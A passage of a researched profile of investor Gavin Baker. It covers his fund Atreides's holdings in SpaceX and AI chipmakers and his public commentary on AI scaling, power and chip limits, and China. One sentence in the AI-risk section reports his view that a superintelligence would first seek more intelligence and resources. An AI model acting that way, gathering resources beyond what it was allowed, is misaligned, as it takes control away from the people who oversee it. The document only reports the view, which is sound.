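SpaceX made up 38% of the stocks, and the next largest holding made up 8%. By the test Baker gave Seides six months earlier, a portfolio like this counts as a stock rather than a fund. However, a 13F combines the listed holdings of all the funds a firm manages. Besides its main hedge funds, Atreides runs a series of smaller funds that each make one particular private investment, the largest worth about $160 million according to AUM13F's *Atreides Management LP*. Some of the SpaceX shares may sit in funds like these, whose clients chose that investment. The filing also leaves out the firm's stakes in unlisted companies,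 and including them would make SpaceX a smaller share of the total.

The four largest chip holdings, Astera, Cerebras, Nvidia and Micron, were worth $2.16 billion, or 20% of the stocks. Atreides also held smaller chip companies, so the total share in chip stocks was higher. At the end of June, eight chipmakers made up 26% of the stocks, or 45% excluding SpaceX.

Over the summer Baker doubled the firm's Astera shares and bought puts on SMH, a chip-stock fund, to offset part of the loss if chip stocks fell generally. Together, the positions make money if Astera does better than other chip companies, even in a falling market. He applies the same reasoning to shorts.

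### From shops and software to AI chips

Atreides began with a much broader mix of investments. In 2020 Baker invested in Block, then called Square, and after good news about Covid vaccines he bought retailers and travel companies, according to The Marque. In late 2021 the firm sold its entire stakes in Twitter and the casino operator Penn, each worth about $350 million.

By September 2023, Atreides's largest stock holding was the chipmaker AMD, at $352 million. The next three were the Singapore shopping and games company Sea, the furniture seller RH, and PayPal, according to FormThirteen.

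Atreides's portfolio shifted most clearly in the first quarter of 2024. The firm bought $298 million of Marvell, which designs chips for data centres, along with $198 million of Astera and $181 million of Micron. It cut its holdings in RH by 72% and in Tesla by 81%, Blarkad reports. In late 2025 it more than tripled its Nvidia stake, bought more of Ciena and of Coherent, which makes lasers for sending data between computers, and halved its holding in the software company GitLab, according to Blarkad. By mid-2026 it also owned $212 million of CoreWeave, which rents out GPUs.

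Baker still invests in his older interests. In the summer of 2026, Atreides bought $269 million of Figma, a design-software company, and $192 million of On, which makes running shoes.

### What became of the private investments

Private Equity List names ten of the firm's early private investments. One was Sonder, which rented out apartments and hotel rooms for short stays and went public in January 2022. In February 2023, Atreides filed an ownership disclosure on Sonder, which the SEC requires from investors who pass 5% of a company. Sonder filed for bankruptcy in November 2025, planning to liquidate, so any stake Atreides still held would have been nearly worthless.

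ACV Auctions, an online marketplace where dealers trade used cars, has survived but done badly since 2023. Atreides owned 10.8 million shares in September 2023, worth about $15 each. In June 2026 it still owned 9.9 million, worth about $7 each. Baker had again added to a losing investment late, buying a few more shares that spring, and the stock has not yet recovered.

Three others were early investments in computing hardware and networks. Mythic designs chips that run AI models using analogue circuits, which need less power. It ran out of cash in November 2022 and raised $13 million in March 2023. Xsight Labs, an Israeli company where Baker is a director, designs chips for cloud data centres. DriveNets makes software for running large networks on standard equipment. Neither Xsight nor DriveNets was among Atreides's listed holdings in June 2026, so they had yet to give the firm a visible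 gain like the one from SpaceX.

SpaceX and Cerebras both first appeared in the firm's 13F for June 2026. Atreides must have owned most of its $4.67 billion SpaceX stake before the listing, because it can hardly have bought that much in three months when it had reported total assets of $8.94 billion that spring. Equibles nevertheless labels both holdings new positions. Outsiders can't calculate the profit on SpaceX without knowing what Atreides paid, but it is probably the most valuable investment the firm has made. Cerebras, which builds AI chips the size of a dinner plate, fell about 20% between June and September, and Atreides bought more.

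Atreides also shares an AI fund with Valor Equity Partners, a Chicago investment firm. Valor's founder, Antonio Gracias, is a close friend of Baker's, and Baker says he modelled much of his private investing on Valor's. The fund, Valor Atreides AI I L.P. (2026), filed a notice with the SEC in February from a Chicago address. Valor manages it, according to Fundable's *Valor Atreides AI Fund*. F4 Fund reports that Valor and the joint fund led a $95 million round for Loop, which applies AI to supply chains.

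Atreides has an indirect stake in xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, through SpaceX, which acquired xAI in February 2026. The notice doesn't show whether the joint fund bought xAI shares.

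## Becoming an AI commentator, 2019 to 2026

Baker built his public following on X, formerly Twitter, where he had about 248,000 followers in June 2026, and on podcasts, many of them hosted by other investors. His subject changed over the seven interviews he has given Patrick O'Shaughnessy, the host of Invest Like the Best, since late 2019. O'Shaughnessy says at the start of the episode *Tech and Consumer Growth Investing* that he met Baker on Twitter. Their first interview covered Apple, Intel and, in most detail, video games.

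In April 2020, Invest Like the Best released the second conversation, which was about investing during the Covid crash. In January 2022 the two men discussed chips, the metaverse and the fall in growth stocks in *The Cyclone Under the Surface*. AI became the main subject in 2024, with *AI, Semiconductors, and the Robotic Frontier*. The fifth conversation, in December 2025, compared Nvidia's chips with Google's, and the sixth, in May 2026, was about the physical limits on AI. Baker had started covering chip companies in 2000, so he was returning to a familiar subject as many more people became interested in it.

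Baker received more invitations to speak. He appeared at a conference run by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, which released the session as *Is there an AI bubble?* (2025) and replayed it the following July. In 2026 he also spoke at the Sohn investment conference and appeared on CNBC and on TBPN, a technology talk show. His interviewers are often friends or co-investors, but O'Shaughnessy, who has invested in at least one of the same companies, regularly asks him for the case against his views.

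### How he follows the field

Baker's first rule is to pay for the best version of every model. In the December 2025 conversation, according to Versolexis's machine transcript, he complained that famous investors were reaching firm conclusions about AI from the free versions. He compared this to judging an adult's abilities by talking to a ten-year-old. The top subscriptions then cost about $200 a month.

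By May 2026 he no longer thought that was enough. AI companies had begun charging by use and limiting how much flat-fee customers could use. He said in The Transcript Desk's *Gavin Baker on Orbital Compute, TSMC, and Frontier Models* that an investor needed a business subscription to a coding agent such as Claude Code or Codex to see what the best models could do.

He also reads X closely. He thinks 500 to 1,000 people really understand the cutting edge of AI, many of them in China, and that everything else in the field follows from what they do. He tries to listen to every podcast with a guest from a leading AI company. That would take about six hours a day, so he has an AI agent pick out the parts likely to interest him.

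This gets him information early, but many of the people he follows work for companies that benefit from optimism about AI. Baker himself cites a bad forecast from inside the industry. In January 2025, Mark Zuckerberg was highly confident that Meta would have the best AI at some point that year. That December, Baker doubted that Meta's AI was in the top hundred.

### Pretraining and the 18-month gap

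Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Researchers call its average error the loss. A scaling law is an observed pattern in which the loss falls predictably as developers increase computing power, data and model size. In a simple version, the part of the loss that training can remove is proportional to C to the power −b, where C is computing power and b is a small number that researchers find by experiment. If b is 0.05, each tenfold increase in computing power cuts that part of the loss by about 11%.

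Nobody knows why this works. Baker compares AI researchers to the ancient Egyptians, who could measure the sun's path precisely without understanding orbits. He therefore treats each new confirmation as important, and he thought Google's Gemini 3, released in November 2025, was one.

His argument starts with Hopper, the generation of Nvidia chips that most AI companies were using. Engineers could not get more than about 200,000 Hoppers to work together on one training run. Nvidia's next generation, Blackwell, arrived late because its racks were hard for data centres to accommodate. Each rack weighs about 3,000 pounds instead of 1,000, draws 130 kilowatts instead of 30, and needs liquid cooling. Pretraining therefore could not grow much, and Baker says that under the scaling law, models should have stopped improving in 2024 and 2025.

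AI kept improving because of reasoning models, which OpenAI introduced in late 2024. After pretraining, developers reward these models for answers that a computer can check, and the models then work through a problem at length before answering. In Baker's account, reasoning filled a gap of about 18 months. Google ended the gap by training Gemini 3 on recent versions of its own AI processor, the TPU (tensor processing unit), so it did not have to wait for Nvidia's Blackwell chips.

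The best later evidence is *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026), by METR, an independent evaluator of AI models. METR used OpenAI's figures on how well its base models predict the company's own code. It calculated that the models' prediction error, or loss, had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025, although standard scaling laws would suggest a slowdown.

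Baker was right that pretraining could still improve models a lot, and progress accelerated at about the time he expected Blackwell chips to have an effect. But he attributes progress mostly to the supply of chips. Improvement beyond what the scaling law predicts suggests that training methods also got much better.

He also exaggerated the gap by calling Gemini 3 "arguably" the first test of pretraining since Hopper came out. A year earlier, on the All-In podcast, he had joined a discussion of how xAI's Grok 3 model would test the scaling laws. xAI released it in February 2025, in the middle of the 18 months.

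### xAI, Blackwell and Google's costs

In the same conversation Baker predicted that xAI would have the first model trained on Blackwell, in early 2026, because it builds data centres faster than anyone else. He also expected the improved Blackwell chips to produce AI text more cheaply than TPUs, which would end Google's position as the lowest-cost producer.

The xAI prediction seems to have failed. OpenAI announced in February 2026 that it had trained GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, with Blackwell systems. It did not specify how much of the pretraining ran on them, so the prediction might still hold under a strict definition of a Blackwell model. Baker had expected xAI's first Blackwell model to be "a big moment". In May he praised its Grok 4.3 as the best low-cost model of its size, but he ranked Anthropic and OpenAI ahead of xAI.

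That same month, Baker said he had been right about Google. He judges AI companies by the Pareto frontier, the set of models that no rival beats on both intelligence and cost. He said Google had dominated the frontier nine months earlier, but Anthropic and OpenAI now did. Gemini 3.1 was barely still on it, he said, and he would bet that Google was subsidising the model. He blamed Google's decline on cautious TPU designs, which he linked to its efforts to depend less on Broadcom, which turns its designs into finished chips.

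This is weak evidence about chips, because a company's place on the frontier also depends on how good its models are and how much profit it takes. Anthropic, one of the two leaders, uses Google's TPUs and Amazon's chips, and in December Baker had credited those chips for its low costs. Its success therefore can't show that Nvidia's chips had become cheaper to run than Google's. Baker had also thought that subsidies would become too painful for Google once it lost its cost advantage, yet he was now betting that Google was still paying them.

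### Watts and wafers

"Watts and wafers" is Baker's phrase for electric power and chip manufacturing capacity, the two physical limits he sees on AI. He told O'Shaughnessy in May that investors should expect an AI bubble, because canals, railways and the internet all attracted so much money that supply ran ahead of demand and a crash followed. He hopes the shortages of power and chip manufacturing capacity will prevent a repeat.

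A company can't install chips that nobody has made or run them without electricity, however much money it raises. Nearly all advanced AI chips come from one manufacturer, TSMC in Taiwan, whose managers fear building too many factories. Baker thinks that if they built as many as Nvidia wants, Nvidia could sell $2 trillion of GPUs in 2026 or 2027, and perhaps more. At some point that would be too many, so the one thing he would watch for signs of a bubble is how fast TSMC expands. TSMC's caution would no longer limit the supply of chips if Intel or Samsung took the business it turns away. He expects the electricity shortage to start easing in 2027 or 2028.

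He sees two other differences from 2000. The companies building data centres pay for them mostly with cash from their businesses rather than debt. He also says that every GPU is in use, whereas 99% of the fibre-optic cable laid in the internet boom sat unused.

GPU rental prices are his most useful evidence. AI shares fell so hard in July 2026 that Baker called it "2022 in a month". He went to Silicon Valley looking for bad news and told O'Shaughnessy that he hadn't found one number showing demand was slowing. Byrne (2026) adds in *There Is No ‘AI Trade’ and Demand Is Only Growing* that the rent for an Nvidia B200, a Blackwell chip, had risen from roughly $2 an hour to about $4 in seven months. If companies had built too much, rents should have fallen. Byrne attributes part of the sell-off to forced selling by Situational Awareness, the heavily indebted fund of former OpenAI researcher Leopold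 Aschenbrenner.

The most serious objection is that the demand itself is artificial. *Portents Of Doom* (2026), an essay on David Rosenthal's technology blog, argues that AI companies had inflated demand with huge subsidies they could no longer afford. High GPU rents don't disprove this, because a company that spends $2 of its investors' money to earn $1 from customers still needs GPUs and pushes up the rent for everyone.

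The main question is whether customers will keep buying when they pay the full cost. Baker's best evidence that they will is Anthropic's growth. He says the company added $11 billion of annualised revenue (the latest month's sales multiplied by twelve) in one month in the spring of 2026. AI companies were moving customers off flat fees at the time, so subsidies alone can't easily explain that growth. Baker is also sure that Anthropic makes a good profit on each answer it sells, but he gave no figures.

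Investors can still overpay for chip stocks during a chip shortage. Baillie Gifford (2026), a Scottish investment firm, told clients that the 12 best-performing stocks in its index over the past year were all related to semiconductors and tended to move together. Baker had a similar worry in May. Everyone he knew like himself was very optimistic about memory chips, and he wished there were more pessimists.

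The shortages continued into December 2026. The International Energy Agency found that grid connections, chip packaging, memory and power equipment were all limiting data centres, as Asianet Newsable reported in *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030* (2026). This supports Baker's description of the limits, but it won't be clear whether they prevent a crash until they ease.

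### Chips for China

China's best AI models are open-weight, meaning anyone can download and run them. Baker predicted in December 2025 that the gap between them and the leading American models would "blow out". China was steering its AI companies towards home-made chips such as Huawei's Ascend, which he thought looked acceptable next to Nvidia's old Hopper chips but not next to its newer Blackwells. He expected China to recognise the mistake in late 2026, which would give the United States leverage. He thought it would be very good if Nvidia could sell Blackwells in China again, because that would revive Chinese open-weight models.

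Critics of American export controls argue that limits even on weaker GPUs may backfire, because Chinese companies that can't buy from Nvidia buy from Huawei instead, which helps Huawei improve its chips faster. Supporters argue that Chinese developers lack computing power more than anything else. Baker pointed out that DeepSeek, one of the strongest of these developers, had admitted this in a technical paper.

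Another of his arguments supports controls, though he didn't make it for that purpose. He said in May that old GPUs may stay useful for 10 or 15 years, because they can process a user's question while newer chips generate the answer. If he is right, even a weak chip is worth a lot to a company that is short of chips.

The gap between the best American and Chinese models has not widened greatly. The show notes for the July conversation on Invest Like the Best list an "Open Source Freak-Out" over the Chinese models Kimi and GLM 5.2, and by December the best Chinese models were only some months behind the best American ones. Baker attributes much of their quality to distillation, which means training a model on another model's answers.

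He may be closer to right about demand for Nvidia's chips. Jensen Huang told a Senate hearing on 3 December that he now believes smugglers are moving computers containing the chips, according to PBS News's *3 takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026).

### What he says about AI risk

In September 2025, Baker said on the *Invested* podcast that he expected artificial superintelligence within ten years. He meant an AI smarter than the smartest human in every discipline. By May 2026 he thought it was "very close".

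He mostly discusses AI's risks from an investor's perspective. In May he told O'Shaughnessy that a superintelligence would probably first want to become smarter and get more resources. He raised this as a threat to AI stocks, because the system might make itself more efficient and need fewer chips. Many AI safety researchers see the same tendency as a threat to humanity. In July he named regulation as the biggest risk to the AI build-out.

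Baker calls himself an AI optimist, but he has worries outside the market. He advises families to agree on a secret word, away from any device, so that a criminal can't use AI to impersonate a relative on a video call. He fears political violence against AI leaders and thinks America's lead in AI could destabilise its relations with rivals. He also finds it a little dystopian that only wealthy people can use the best AI.

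### The Nvidia letter and his own holdings

Huang resigned as Nvidia's president, chief executive and director on 12 November 2026, after reports about his personal relationships and during a board investigation. The next day Brad Gerstner, who runs the investment firm Altimeter Capital, posted a letter on X that Baker had also signed. They asked the board to take its time over the company's leadership and to consider Huang's possible return, according to Ya Libnan's *Nvidia board urged to consider ‘potential return of Jensen Huang’* (2026). A separate, blunter open letter demanded that Nvidia reinstate him. Its organisers counted more than 150,000 signatures, including Musk's, but nobody could verify them, according to Evertiq's *Open letter demands Nvidia’s board bring back Jensen Huang* (2026).

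Altimeter and Atreides together disclosed about $2.13 billion of Nvidia stock as of 30 June, of which Atreides owned only about $250 million. Their combined stake would have been about 0.05% of Nvidia at its September 2025 value of $4.3 trillion, so the two men had far more influence through their audience than through their shareholder votes.

The board was also investigating reports that a foreign intelligence operation had targeted Huang, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Investors Urge Deliberate CEO Search, Keep Huang Return Open* (2026). The commentator Bill George argued in Fortune that the board had finally faced a national security problem it had neglected (*What a tiny chorus of the 'Bring Back Jensen' tech bros gets wrong*, 2026).

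Nvidia reinstated Huang on 23 November. NPR reported in *Trump claims credit as Jensen Huang returns to Nvidia* (2026) that the board cited US government input in concluding that his return posed no security risk, and that President Trump claimed credit. Baker had wanted to keep Huang's return possible, but he had asked for a slower process, and nothing shows that the letter caused the reinstatement.

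Baker's investment in Nvidia was public when he signed. His interest in SpaceX, which owns xAI, is easier for a listener to miss, even though Atreides's stake in SpaceX was nearly 19 times its Nvidia stake at the end of June. That month, on a podcast that Gerstner hosts, Baker called SpaceX a "must-buy" for most institutional investors, according to The Transcript Desk's *The SpaceX IPO, Fable 5, AI Capex Update & Market Check*.

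Baker sometimes discloses his interests as he talks. In May he mentioned that Atreides had invested in the chipmaker Cerebras before it went public and that he had backed Astera Labs early. In the same conversation, shortly before SpaceX listed its shares, he argued at length that the company would succeed in putting data centres in orbit, and he dismissed most of the doubters as not smart or practical enough to work at SpaceX. But his stake in the company does not appear in the transcript. Regular listeners may have known about it, and in July the title of *CNBC's interview with early SpaceX investor Gavin Baker* (2026) made it plain.

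Baker's stake in SpaceX doesn't make his arguments about it wrong, and he presumably invested because he believed what he now says. He also sometimes acts on his warnings. After worrying in May that everyone liked memory chips, he sold more than half of the firm's Micron shares over the summer.

People who listen to Baker still hear about only some of his fund's investments. Atreides bought its puts on chip stocks in the same summer that he was describing strong demand for AI, and outsiders could learn about them only from the 13F filing due in mid-November.
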